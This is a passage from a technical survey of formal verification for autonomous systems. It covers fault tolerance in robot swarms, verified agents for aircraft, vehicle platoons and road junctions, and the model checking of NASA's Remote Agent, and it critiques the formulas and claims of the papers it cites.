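Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can solve the parameterised problem in general. For the templates above, this can be shown using a machine with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero, which can compute anything a Turing machine can. The environment runs the machine's program, and the number of robots in local state *c* is the value of one counter. To raise the counter, the environment moves an idle robot into *c*. To test for zero, it uses a global-synchronous action for which robots in *c* are never ready, so the action can happen only if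 *c* is empty. If a program halts, its counters stay below some finite limit, so a large enough swarm can run it to the end. The property "the program never halts" therefore holds at every swarm size exactly when the program runs forever, and an algorithm that could always check this property would solve the halting problem.

### Cutoffs and counters

Some systems are simple enough that this result does not apply to them. One approach is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that a property true at that size is true at every larger size. The engineer then checks each size up to the cutoff with an ordinary model checker. Cutoffs exist when extra robots produce no new behaviour. For example, if robots affect each other only through an environment with a few states, a handful of robots may be able to produce every influence that a thousand could. It is difficult to prove that a number is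 a cutoff. In the charging example, five appears to be a cutoff, but the property fails with six robots. No procedure can find a cutoff for every system, so existing procedures sometimes stop without finding one.

The other approach, counter abstraction, records which local states are occupied but not exactly how many robots are in each. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, illustrate it with robots that start in state 0 and move to state 1 with probability one half each time they act. Fifty of these robots have 2⁵⁰ joint states, or about 10¹⁵. If the property concerns only one robot, the abstraction keeps that robot's state and the set of states that the others occupy, which is {0}, {0, 1} or {1}. Six abstract states therefore cover every swarm of two or more. When one of the other robots leaves state 0, the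 abstraction allows 0 either to drop out of the set, because that robot was the last one there, or to stay, because others remain.

Because the abstraction doesn't record exactly how many robots are in each state, it contains runs that no real swarm can produce, in which robots keep leaving state 0 forever without emptying it. If a property of all runs holds in the abstraction, it holds for swarms of every size, but real swarms may still satisfy a property that fails there. The abstraction is finite but can be very large. A robot with 400 local states gives up to 2⁴⁰⁰ sets of states, or about 10¹²⁰, although runs may reach only a tiny fraction of them.

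### Fixing the share of faulty robots

To study faults, Kouvaros and Lomuscio add a second template. A faulty robot can do everything a nominal one can, and can also suffer the failure modes described earlier, such as a variable that is inverted or stuck. Each faulty robot, rather than a separate fault injector, chooses at its first step whether it will ever be able to fail. If so, it may then attach a fault to any normal action, so that the action changes one variable wrongly and updates the others as usual.

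Kouvaros and Lomuscio set out to check whether a property holds in every swarm of *n* robots of which *n*/λ, rounded down, are faulty. Checking every mixture of the two templates would not show how many faults the swarm tolerates, because a violation might come from a swarm in which every robot is faulty. Their model adds a start-up phase in which all the robots wait while the environment assigns roles in a fixed rotation, several nominal robots and then one faulty one. A global-synchronous action ends this phase and starts the mission.

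Every swarm generated in this way has the intended share of faulty robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state a theorem that the original swarm tolerates that share exactly when the new system satisfies the property at every size. This reduces the fault problem to an ordinary parameterised one, which their tool, MCMAS-PFI, passes to an existing checker, MCMAS-P.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the rotation assigns a faulty role, which affects how to read the main result. In the formal problem statement, one robot in every λ is faulty, and another passage agrees, describing one faulty robot for every λ − 1 nominal ones. Elsewhere, the environment assigns λ nominal roles before each faulty one, so one robot in every λ + 1 is faulty.

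### The Alpha algorithm on 25 cells

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the method on Alpha, an algorithm that Winfield and colleagues published in 2008 for keeping a swarm together with short-range wireless sensors. Each robot counts the neighbours within range and is "connected" if there are enough of them. It then follows four rules:

| Mode | Connected | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | yes | Moves forward |
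| Forward | no | Turns round and switches to coherence mode |
| Coherence | no | Moves forward |
| Coherence | yes | Turns 90° at random and switches to forward mode |

A robot that loses the group thus turns back, keeps going until it finds the others, and then sets off in a new direction. In the model, the robots move on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join. They have a range of one cell and need two neighbours to be connected. The property to check is that every nominal robot knows it will be connected infinitely often:

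∀v: K_v GF connected(v)

The faults affect a robot's direction, its mode and its detection of neighbours. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked four fault-tolerance patterns, including complete tolerance and guaranteed recovery. All four held at λ = 4 and failed at λ = 3.

| λ | Faulty share if one robot in λ is faulty | Faulty share if there is one per λ nominal robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20% | Holds |
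| 3 | 33% | 25% | Fails |

They conclude that Alpha tolerates these faults in a swarm of any size as long as fewer than 33 per cent of the robots are faulty. Even on the more favourable reading, the results do not support so broad a conclusion. A swarm of ten with three faulty robots is within that limit but has more faults than the λ = 4 result covers. The failure at λ = 3 does not establish whether this swarm would tolerate them, because it means only that some swarm fails.

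The claim of "any size" is also limited because the arena does not grow with the swarm. A thousand robots on 25 cells average forty to a cell, so a robot is unlikely to lose its neighbours. The result therefore covers crowded swarms of every size, but a thousand robots spread over a large field would need a different model.

By the paper's definition, the proposition `injected` is true only when it is true of every robot in the swarm. It is never true of a nominal robot, so in a mixed swarm the recovery pattern AG(injected → AF φ) would hold however badly the robots behaved. Since the tool reported that the formula failed at λ = 3, the tool probably requires `injected` only of the faulty robots. Even then, the formula tests recovery only from moments when every faulty robot's latest action was faulty.

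### Finding the smallest share that breaks a property

With the 2017 method, an engineer has to try values of λ one at a time. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) calculate the breaking point directly. For a given number of robots, they build a model in which every robot can fail. A robot that never fails behaves like a nominal one, so this single model covers every mixture of faulty and nominal robots.

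The algorithm then applies the labelling method described earlier to the negated property, and attaches to each mark the smallest share of failed robots that is enough to make that part of the formula true:

- For a basic fact, the label is the share of robots that have failed so far.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the larger of the two labels, and for "φ or ψ" the smaller.
- For "robot *i* considers φ possible", it is the smallest label among the states that look the same to *i*.
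- For "some run reaches φ", the algorithm works backwards from the states where φ is true and gives each earlier state the smallest label among its successors.
- For "φ stays true forever on some run", it repeatedly discards states with no successor left in the set, and raises labels where every remaining successor has a higher one.

The label on the initial state determines the swarm's fault tolerance. Suppose a formation of three robots splits only after two of them have failed. The split state has the label 2/3, and working backwards gives the same label to the state with two failures, the state with one failure and finally the initial state. The formation therefore tolerates one failure but not two.

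The paper explains this rule correctly in words, but its formula uses the share of robots that have already failed in the next state instead of that state's label. In the example, the formula would give the initial state a label of 1/3, making the formation look more fragile than it is.

To cover all sizes, Kouvaros and colleagues first look for a cutoff for the system of possibly faulty robots. They then run the algorithm for every number of robots up to the cutoff, or up to a chosen number *d* if that is larger, and report the smallest share found. They applied it to three systems:

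- Train-gate controller: trains share a tunnel, and a faulty train can get stuck in it. A train in the tunnel must know that no other train is there.
- Collective transport: robots attached to an object agree on a direction by averaging the directions that they receive from three neighbours. A faulty robot chooses the wrong one. All the other robots must always move towards the target.
- Alpha: the setting is the same as before, but the only fault is that a robot fails to change direction.

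| System | Cutoff | Smallest share that breaks the property | Time | Time when trying one share after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-gate controller | 3 | 33% | 1 s | 1 s |
| Collective transport | 2 | 50% | 16 s | 36 s |
| Alpha | 4 | 33% | 986 s | 1,980 s |

In the figures Kouvaros and colleagues report, the new method is about twice as fast on the two swarms, although they describe it as an order of magnitude faster.

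### What 33 per cent guarantees

It would be natural to read the table as saying that Alpha works whenever less than a third of the swarm is faulty. The paper's fourth theorem promises less. If the algorithm reports a share λ (which here is the faulty share itself, not its inverse), the property is certain to hold at every size only when the faulty share is below λ − 1/*d*. The paper sets *d* equal to the cutoff in each case, which gives these guarantees:

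- Train-gate controller: 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- Collective transport: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- Alpha: 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

For the first two systems, the theorem guarantees nothing once there is any fault, because the tests used very few agents. With one fault, the smallest possible faulty share is 33 per cent for at most three trains and 50 per cent for at most two robots. The results show only that one fault was enough to break each property. If extra trains can wait outside the tunnel while the same three repeat the bad run, one stuck train in a hundred is also enough, and the true breaking point is close to zero.

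For Alpha, tolerance of any share below 1/12 means at most four faulty robots in a swarm of fifty, whereas "below 33 per cent" would mean sixteen. The older method gives a better guarantee here, since its result at λ = 4 covers twelve faulty robots in fifty, or ten on the less favourable reading, and included direction faults. An engineer could improve the newer result by choosing a larger *d*. If the reported share stayed at 1/3, *d* = 12 would guarantee tolerance of any share below 1/4. But this would require checking swarms of up to twelve robots, and checking four already took over sixteen minutes.

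### Robots that fail by chance

Many swarm algorithms are designed to be random, and many faults also occur at random. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2020), Lomuscio and Pirovano extended their counter abstraction to random faults. The user supplies a fault profile, which gives the probability of each fault for every combination of a robot's local state and action. A robot can have at most one fault per action. The user also supplies the probability that a robot is of the faulty kind. Each robot's kind is chosen at random during a start-up phase, so the number of faulty robots varies from run to run. If the probability is 0.1, a swarm of fifty has five faulty robots on average but may have none or ten.

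The abstraction keeps the probabilities of individual actions and merges swarms of all sizes into one model, as in the two-state example. This model is a Markov decision process in which the choices left open are mainly about which robot acts next. A schedule is a rule for making these choices, and PRISM computes the highest or lowest probability of an event over all schedules.

The case study is a foraging swarm. A resting robot starts to search with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. After two unsuccessful steps it goes back to rest. A robot that finds food collects it and carries it to the nest, but whenever it moves with food, it may drop it and return with nothing. The abstract model had about 2 × 10⁶ states and 46 × 10⁶ transitions. It took about 400 seconds to build and 5 seconds to check. The property was

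Pmax≤*p* [F<*k* deposited2]

which means that, under any schedule, the swarm delivers two units of food in fewer than *k* steps with probability at most *p*. As one would expect, this limit fell as dropping food became more likely and rose with the number of steps. If the robots always dropped their food, it was zero.

Lomuscio and Pirovano's conclusion that a swarm with faults can still succeed with high probability, given enough time, is true only of the best case. Pmax is the probability of success when the schedule always picks the most promising robot to act next, and a swarm with a Pmax of 0.95 may almost always fail under another schedule. The abstraction can also exaggerate this maximum because it includes runs that no real swarm can produce, so their 2019 theorem extends only upper limits to swarms of every size. Their suggested formula for recovery requires a maximum above 0.9,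 so one favourable schedule would satisfy it, and the abstraction cannot prove it for swarms of every size.

A worst-case guarantee needs an upper limit on failure. To show that the swarm succeeds with probability at least 0.9 under every schedule, an engineer would check

Pmax≤0.1 [¬F<*k* deposited2]

(In general, the lowest probability of success equals 1 minus the highest probability of failure. The 2019 paper gives an incorrect conversion.) The theorem could extend this result to swarms of every size, but the foraging swarm would probably fail the check. In the 2019 version of the model, only one robot acts at a time. With *k* robots, a schedule can give each of the first *k* − 1 steps to a different robot, so that none gets past its first action and no food arrives. A useful guarantee therefore also needs a scheduling assumption, such as that every robot acts once in each round.

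Larger models also soon require a lot of computation. In the 2019 study, which did not model faults, a model with food up to three steps away and searches of up to three steps had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. With food up to five steps away, the tool exceeded its 150-second limit.

### Robots that lie

The robots in these studies malfunction, but they do not try to do harm. Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different neighbours. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) studies robots that have to meet at one point. It explains that tolerating crashes is not enough because a Byzantine robot can keep moving to hinder the others, whereas a crashed robot stays where it is.

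Parameterised checking can handle Byzantine faults when the robots' decisions depend on counting votes. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) uses an example in which each of *n* participants sends a vote for 0 or 1 to everyone. A participant accepts a value that receives at least *n* − *t* votes, where *t* is the largest number of liars allowed. With ten participants and three liars, a value needs seven votes. The liars can send 0 to some participants and 1 to others, so each value needs only four honest votes. For two honest participants to accept opposite values would take eight honest votes, but there are only seven. With nine participants and three liars, a value needs six votes, so if the six honest participants split three and three, both values can be accepted. Requiring *n* > 3*t* prevents this.

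Eichler and Jacobs model only the honest participants. They account for liars by lowering the number of honest votes needed from *n* − *t* to *n* − *t* − *f*, where *f* is the actual number of liars. The checker treats *n*, *t* and *f* as unknowns, so it can use the exact condition *n* > 3*t* instead of testing particular fractions such as a quarter and a third. Users can also verify part of an algorithm and then replace it with a single step that all participants take together. Such steps make the problem undecidable in general, but the method always gives an answer if the number of these steps in a run has a known limit. The models leave out position and movement, so they suit a swarm's voting better than its flocking.

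Some robot experiments also combine voting with a limit of about one-third faulty robots. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), in which robots report observations to a blockchain, states that 12 robots tolerate 4 faulty ones and 48 tolerate 16. The bound *n* > 3*t* would exclude exactly a third, so the two results must rest on different protocols or assumptions. The paper also warns that with 4 attackers among the 12, one honest mistake by another robot can delay agreement or lead to a wrong one.

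### When the share of faults is the wrong measure

Limiting faulty robots to a third of the swarm makes sense if every robot receives every vote, but in the transport system each robot receives votes from only three neighbours. In a swarm of a hundred, three faulty neighbours may send a robot the wrong way even if the other 96 robots work correctly.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports simulations of swarms of 5, 10 and 20 foraging robots, with sensor or motor faults in 20, 40 or 60 per cent of them. In open surroundings, a motor failure could cripple one robot with little or no effect on the rest. Failures affected other robots more in confined spaces, or when robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. The swarms were no longer robust when too few working robots remained or when others depended on a failed one. The number of working robots can matter more than the share. If a job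 needs six robots, a swarm of 20 can still do it after losing 60 per cent, but a swarm of 5 is too small even without faults.

The share of Byzantine robots can also change during a mission, which the 2017 method, with its fixed start-up phase, does not allow for. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a swarm starts with 12 robots and keeps receiving newcomers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being Byzantine. The members vote to expel suspects. With one setting, the number of Byzantine robots fell almost to zero, even when they behaved cleverly. With another, newcomers gained voting power too early and more of the Byzantine robots stayed. The votes also expelled many honest robots, because the rule for detecting collusion flagged estimates close to the swarm's average, and honest estimates converge on that average too.

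Population protocols model very large groups of simple agents, such as tiny sensors, that meet in pairs and compute something about the whole group. Earlier work showed how to tolerate a fixed number of crashes, regardless of the population's size. *Monadic Presburger Predicates have Robust Population Protocols* (2026) gives protocols for a class of these computations in which the number of tolerated crashes is no longer constant. This is closer to what a swarm engineer needs, although the model does not require agents to avoid collisions.

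In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) present a method for preventing collisions between drones in a swarm. Of 330 recent papers they reviewed on controlling, verifying or managing swarms, only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and only 1 per cent flew more than three drones. Their own swarm has eight. Each drone repeatedly calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts the box and takes avoiding action if another drone's box overlaps its own. They report 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six with the whole swarm, in which the drones avoided all collisions despite wind, GPS errors and lost messages. Each check takes about half a second, including 300 to 500 milliseconds for broadcasting. Because the drones share one radio network, the delay will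 probably grow with the swarm, and the flights with eight drones do not show whether the method would still be fast enough with fifty.

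## Verified decision-making in aircraft and road vehicles

Pilotless aircraft in shared airspace and driverless cars on public roads must follow rules written for people. Fisher and his colleagues used AJPF to check three agents for such vehicles: one that flies an aircraft, one that joins and leaves a line of vehicles on a motorway, and one that enters road junctions. As in the earlier radar example, proving that each agent decides correctly given its beliefs does not prove that the vehicle behaves safely.

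### An agent in place of the pilot

In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a basic aircraft controller in Promela and used SPIN to check it against a few of Britain's Rules of the Air. They also wrote a Java version, which was easier to connect to a flight simulator. Webster, Cameron and colleagues developed that version further in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

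A Gwendolen agent called the Executive takes a simulated aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting at one airport to taxiing at another. A planner calculates the routes, and a flight control system, not the Executive, steers the aircraft along them. The Executive queries seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and a sensor that detects other aircraft. Information arrives only in response to these queries, which keeps the state space small.

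The study lists 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air and fourteen from expert interviews about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule. The other two concern a minimum distance and a fuel reading. The checks assume the sensors are accurate.

The Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers it impractical to formalise them all, and notes that some passages have several possible readings. These are four of the rules that Webster and colleagues chose:

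| Rule | What the formula requires | What it leaves to other components |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually enters the emergency avoidance phase | The planner must choose a route to the right |
| No taxiing without permission | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | The planner must choose only routes that the clearance covers |
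| No flying within 500 feet of a person, vessel, vehicle or structure | If the sensor gives a 500-foot warning in flight, the agent eventually enters the avoidance phase | The sensor must give the warning in time, and the aircraft must then keep its distance |
| No departure for certain airports without radio contact if the forecast is bad | If the agent believes these conditions hold while it is waiting to leave, it stays there forever | The weather reports must be correct |

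An aircraft that always turned left could satisfy the first formula. The third replaces a prohibition with a requirement to respond, but sets no deadline. The fourth is stricter than the rule because it keeps the aircraft on the ground even if the sky later clears.

### Five hundred feet in two simulations

To check the distance itself, Webster and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no warnings with a simple physical model. An intruder flies straight at the aircraft, at the same height, and never gives way. When it comes within sensor range, the agent orders a turn to the right. The property is:

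□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The model adds this belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the agent cannot be wrong about it. In effect, the formula describes the modelled aircraft's position.

AJPF verified the property for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, a total of 1,001 encounters. Each encounter can unfold in only one way, so this is closer to running many simulations than to searching through an agent's choices. Webster and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to testing, but point out that AJPF checks the property at every step and returns any run that violates it.

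They compared the model with a detailed flight simulator at a sensor range of 20,000 feet:

| Version | Smallest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Model with turns of 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

All three distances are safe, but both versions of the model overestimate the distance, so a proof based on either could wrongly show that an aircraft with a weaker sensor is safe. If both aircraft fly at constant speed, the distance is proportional to the sensor range, minus a fixed amount for the slow turn. On these figures, the simulated aircraft would break the 500-foot rule at a sensor range of about 14,000 feet, while the model with instant turns would satisfy the rule down to about 9,000 feet.

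The physical model also covers much less than the yes-or-no model, which includes every moment at which a warning could arrive. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models at different levels of detail. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls checks against the Rules of the Air "necessary, though not sufficient" for confidence in an autonomous aircraft.

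### A fuel reading that stayed too long

Some of the properties failed at first, and Webster and colleagues describe one case in detail. The agent was supposed to delete every fuel reading eventually:

□(B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) → ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the reading. In under six minutes, AJPF found a counterexample in which the aircraft had reached its destination but the agent still held an old reading. The agent received fuel readings at three points in the flight but deleted them at only two. With two readings in its belief base, it might have used the wrong one and approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel.

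Flight simulator trials had missed the mistake because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After the programmers added a deletion to one plan, AJPF verified the property in just under two hours, exploring 365 states.

The verified property still does not exclude the danger, because it requires each reading to disappear eventually but allows a new one to arrive first. A formula that forbids two different readings at the same time would address the problem directly.

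### Joining and leaving a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In the system that Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, describe, each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent. A vehicle joins the middle of the line as follows:

1. Its agent asks the leader for a place.
2. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then sends its agreement.
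3. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle in front.
5. At less than 20 metres, it switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader has the vehicle behind return to the normal spacing of about 5 metres, and confirms that the joining is complete.

To leave, a vehicle gets permission, increases its distance, returns control to the driver, changes lane and reports to the leader.

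The most important property is that the agent does not start a lane change before it believes it has the leader's agreement:

□(G(car, join) → (¬A(car, change_lane) W B(car, agreement)))

W means "unless" and works like U, except that the second part need never happen. Kamali and colleagues write most of their properties in a simpler form, such as "if the agent *never* believes it has the agreement, it never starts the lane change". This form is enough to rule out an early lane change, provided that the modelled leader can stay silent forever and the agent keeps its goal. Taken alone, the formula allows a run in which the vehicle changes lane first and receives the agreement later. But the agent cannot foresee which messages will arrive, so if it ever changed lane early, AJPF would also explore a run with the same beginning in which the agreement never came, and that run would violate the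 formula.

AJPF also verified that the agent never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. A faulty distance sensor could still cause the agent to switch on automatic steering at any distance.

Checking the agent took about 12 hours, because AJPF tries every combination of messages and perceptions. The same method could not handle the whole platoon, and AJPF cannot measure time.

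### Combining AJPF with Uppaal

Kamali and colleagues therefore modelled a leader and three followers for UPPAAL as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They reduced each agent to the messages and commands it sends and receives. In the model, changing lane takes 20 ± 5 seconds, while adjusting the spacing and closing up take 10 ± 5 seconds each. UPPAAL needed less than 3 seconds to verify properties such as these:

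- A vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the vehicle behind has made room.
- Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.
- Leaving takes between 30 and 50 seconds.

The last two results do not fit the stated delays. Joining consists of making room, changing lane, closing up and restoring the spacing, which should take between 30 and 70 seconds. Leaving should take between 20 and 40 seconds. The reported figures would be right if each action took at least its average time and at most ten seconds longer, so the model may have used different delays. An engineer would need to find out which delays it used before using the figures as time limits.

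A theorem combines the two sets of results. If each agent satisfies its belief properties in an environment without clocks, and the timed model with simplified agents satisfies the timing properties, then the complete system satisfies both sets of properties.

The untimed model of the agent's surroundings must allow every behaviour that the timed model allows. For example, "a reply arrives within three seconds" becomes "a reply eventually arrives". If the agent decides correctly however long the reply takes, it also decides correctly when the reply arrives within three seconds. In the timed model, a simpler automaton with the same inputs and outputs can replace the agent's program without changing the timing, because the program contains no delays of its own.

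The requirements must also state timing conditions and beliefs separately. They can combine "the vehicle finishes within five seconds" with "the agent believes it has started", but cannot include "the agent believes it will finish within five seconds".

The weakest part of the verification is the simplified agent, which Kamali and colleagues wrote by hand. They extracted temporal formulas from it and verified them on the real program. But if the program can send a message in circumstances that none of the formulas cover, UPPAAL may never check the consequences. The researchers planned to have AJPF generate the simplified agent's automaton instead, much as it exports models to SPIN.

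### When a message or a controller fails

AJPF verified that the joining vehicle stays in its lane if the leader's agreement never arrives. In the UPPAAL model, if the driver takes too long to change lane, the leader eventually stops waiting for a report, orders the gap closed and becomes ready for the next request.

The UPPAAL model does not include the loss of a vehicle's report that it has changed lane. If that happened, the leader would order the gap closed with the vehicle in it. UPPAAL cannot find this run because the model uses synchronised channels, in which sender and receiver always act together. A driver who changes lane just after the time limit would also enter a closing gap, and Kamali and colleagues describe no message that withdraws the agreement. Preventing a collision would then depend on the distance controllers, which they left to conventional control engineering.

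The timed model also assumes that vehicles always adjust their spacing and close up on time. The design had two procedures for slow communication, one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay and one to dissolve it if the delay persisted. Kamali and colleagues left both out of the verified program because AJPF could not verify any property once they were included, so the proofs do not cover the agent's response to one of the faults it was designed to handle. Letting channels in the UPPAAL model drop messages would be a quick first step, since the UPPAAL checks take only seconds.

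Kamali and colleagues report no errors in the agent. They ran the system in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and on small outdoor rovers.

The proofs also assumed that lane changes were safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) replaces this assumption with a controller that keeps track of space. Each vehicle reserves the road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, it claims a space, much like using a turn signal, and converts the claim into a reservation only if it decides this is safe. Overlapping reservations count as a collision even if the vehicles do not touch. With only minor changes to the agent's program, the proof now covers part of the vehicle's physical safety, but it still depends on each vehicle perceiving the others correctly.

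### From the Highway Code to a formula

Rules 170 to 183 of the British Highway Code cover junctions. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a gap large enough to enter safely. In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher turn such a rule into a program in stages. They name the objects, such as a junction or a safe gap, and the actions, such as watching and entering, and connect these with temporal operators. They then write a plan for each action, using beliefs gained from earlier actions as its conditions. The resulting agent watches the junction, checks whether anyone is crossing, looks for a gap and enters.

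Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, give this formula for when the car may enter:

□((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter))

The formula means that if the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a gap, then the junction stays clear until the car enters. Unlike the rule, it does not forbid the car to enter without a gap, because the left-hand side is then false. It also restricts the pedestrians. If someone steps out before the car moves, the formula is false even though the car has done nothing wrong. Finally, the until operator U requires the car to enter eventually, whereas the rule only permits it to enter.

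A second formula requires the car to give way if it is watching and someone is crossing. A car that never watches and enters immediately satisfies both formulas. A better version of the main prohibition would be □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬cross)).

The printed formula for rule 172, on giving way, has "and" where it needs "implies", so it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating formal properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. Such translations might have exposed these mistakes.

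Even a correct formula omits some of the information in a rule. The Highway Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice, but the formula represents both with □. The size of a safe gap depends on the speed of the approaching traffic, but the formula records only whether the gap is safe, which another component has to determine. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) restores some of this information with a logic that can specify that the free space is directly in front of the car.

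Formalising the rules can also reveal problems in the original text. Alves and colleagues found that rules 175 and 176 overlap, and proposed a combined rule for automated vehicles. The formulas need updating when the law changes. Under rule 170 as revised in January 2022, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are waiting to cross. The 2021 agent does not represent this case.

### Thirty properties of a junction

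The 2021 study checked rules 170 to 172 on a junction of nine squares. The environment model chooses at random which sign is present, whether someone is crossing and whether there is a gap. UPPAAL verified 18 properties of a timed design in at most 0.01 seconds each. AJPF verified 12 properties of the Gwendolen program in 6 to 10 seconds each, with 703 states. Alves and colleagues report no errors.

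The most useful AJPF result is that the car never enters while it believes there is a road user on the square it is watching:

□(A(car, enter) → ¬B(car, road_user))

The formula for rule 170 should have had the same form as this one, which concerns only the agent's decision and so does not protect a cyclist whom the camera misses.

One of the UPPAAL properties concerns the road users themselves. It requires that the car has not entered the junction whenever someone is crossing. However carefully the car drives, this property can hold only if nobody in the model ever steps out while the car is in the junction.

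Two AJPF properties were meant to show that the agent selects the right rules for each sign. One of them is:

(B(car, sign) ∧ B(car, stopped)) → □G(car, rules_170_171)

Without a □ in front, the formula applies only to the start of the run, when the car does not yet believe it has stopped. It is therefore true whatever the agent does later. Adding □ would make it false, because at a give-way sign the agent also records that it has stopped but adopts a different goal.

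The timed design allows the car up to three time units to watch for road users and up to five to wait. Alves and colleagues chose these limits themselves. They conclude that the limits are reasonable and could inform a digital Highway Code, but their four UPPAAL properties confirm only that the model stays within the limits. The study does not cover the car's speed, its path or collision avoidance.

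### From simulations to real vehicles

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) continues work on the junction rules by writing them in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute, and using them with a simulation of agents. A vehicle stopped at a sign queries the rule base to check whether it "can" enter, meaning whether it has permission. This preserves the difference between "may" and "must" that the earlier formula lost. People and vehicles could also use the same text, so nobody would have to maintain separate versions.

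None of these projects reports an agent controlling a car on a public road or an aircraft in shared airspace. Webster's aircraft and the junction agents ran only in simulation, and the platoon's agents advanced no further than the outdoor rovers. The eight-drone swarm of 2026 flew outdoors, but its safety method does not involve verifying a BDI agent's program.

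## Verification and fault injection for spacecraft and rovers

In May 1999, an autonomous program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Remote Agent was not a BDI program, but it divided the work in a similar way. A planner chose activities to achieve the mission's goals, an executive commanded the spacecraft to carry them out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone looked for faults. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center had model checked part of the executive two years earlier. About 20 hours into the flight experiment, the executive stopped because of a programming mistake that closely matched one the team had found.

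### A signal that arrives too early

The executive runs many tasks at once, and these can conflict, as when one needs a camera on and another tries to switch it off. Each task therefore uses a shared table to lock the properties it depends on, and a database records which properties currently hold on board. A background task called the daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes, then compares the two and interrupts any task that depends on a property that no longer holds.

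Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how the team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line Promela model and used SPIN to check two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked property breaks, the tasks that depend on it must eventually find out:

□(broken → ◇informed)

The check found five mistakes, one of which only made the program run some code twice. In another, the daemon could interrupt a task just as the task was releasing a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such interruptions, but not the release itself.

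The daemon contained the mistake that mattered later. Before it goes to sleep, it compares a counter of events with the value it last saw, in case something has happened while it was busy. SPIN found this run:

1. The daemon finds the table and the database consistent.
2. It finds the counter unchanged, so it is about to sleep.
3. A property breaks, which raises the counter and sends a signal.
4. The daemon goes to sleep.

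A signal wakes only tasks that are already waiting, so the daemon misses this one, and other tasks keep relying on the broken property until a later event wakes it. The team suggested putting the test and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, whereas SPIN took at most 20 seconds to explore between 3,000 and 200,000 states per model.

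### The deadlock in flight

The executive froze on 18 May 1999, with 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives complete. Two of its tasks took turns, each sleeping until the other sent a signal. One of them had the same gap as the daemon between checking its counter and going to sleep. A signal arrived in that gap, so the task missed it and went to sleep while the other task was already waiting for a reply. Any change on board would have woken the daemon, but only the other task's signal could wake each of these two, so neither ran again.

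The experiment's engineers found the cause that day and achieved the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on the Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of ground testing.

That same Friday, the Ames team received the executive's code and tried to find the mistake, knowing only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another wrote a small Java model of them, and by Sunday morning their model checker, the first version of Java PathFinder, had found the deadlock. This version translated Java into Promela, and the team had started building it because translating by hand in 1997 had been so slow. A later version, rebuilt as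 a virtual machine, became the basis of AJPF.

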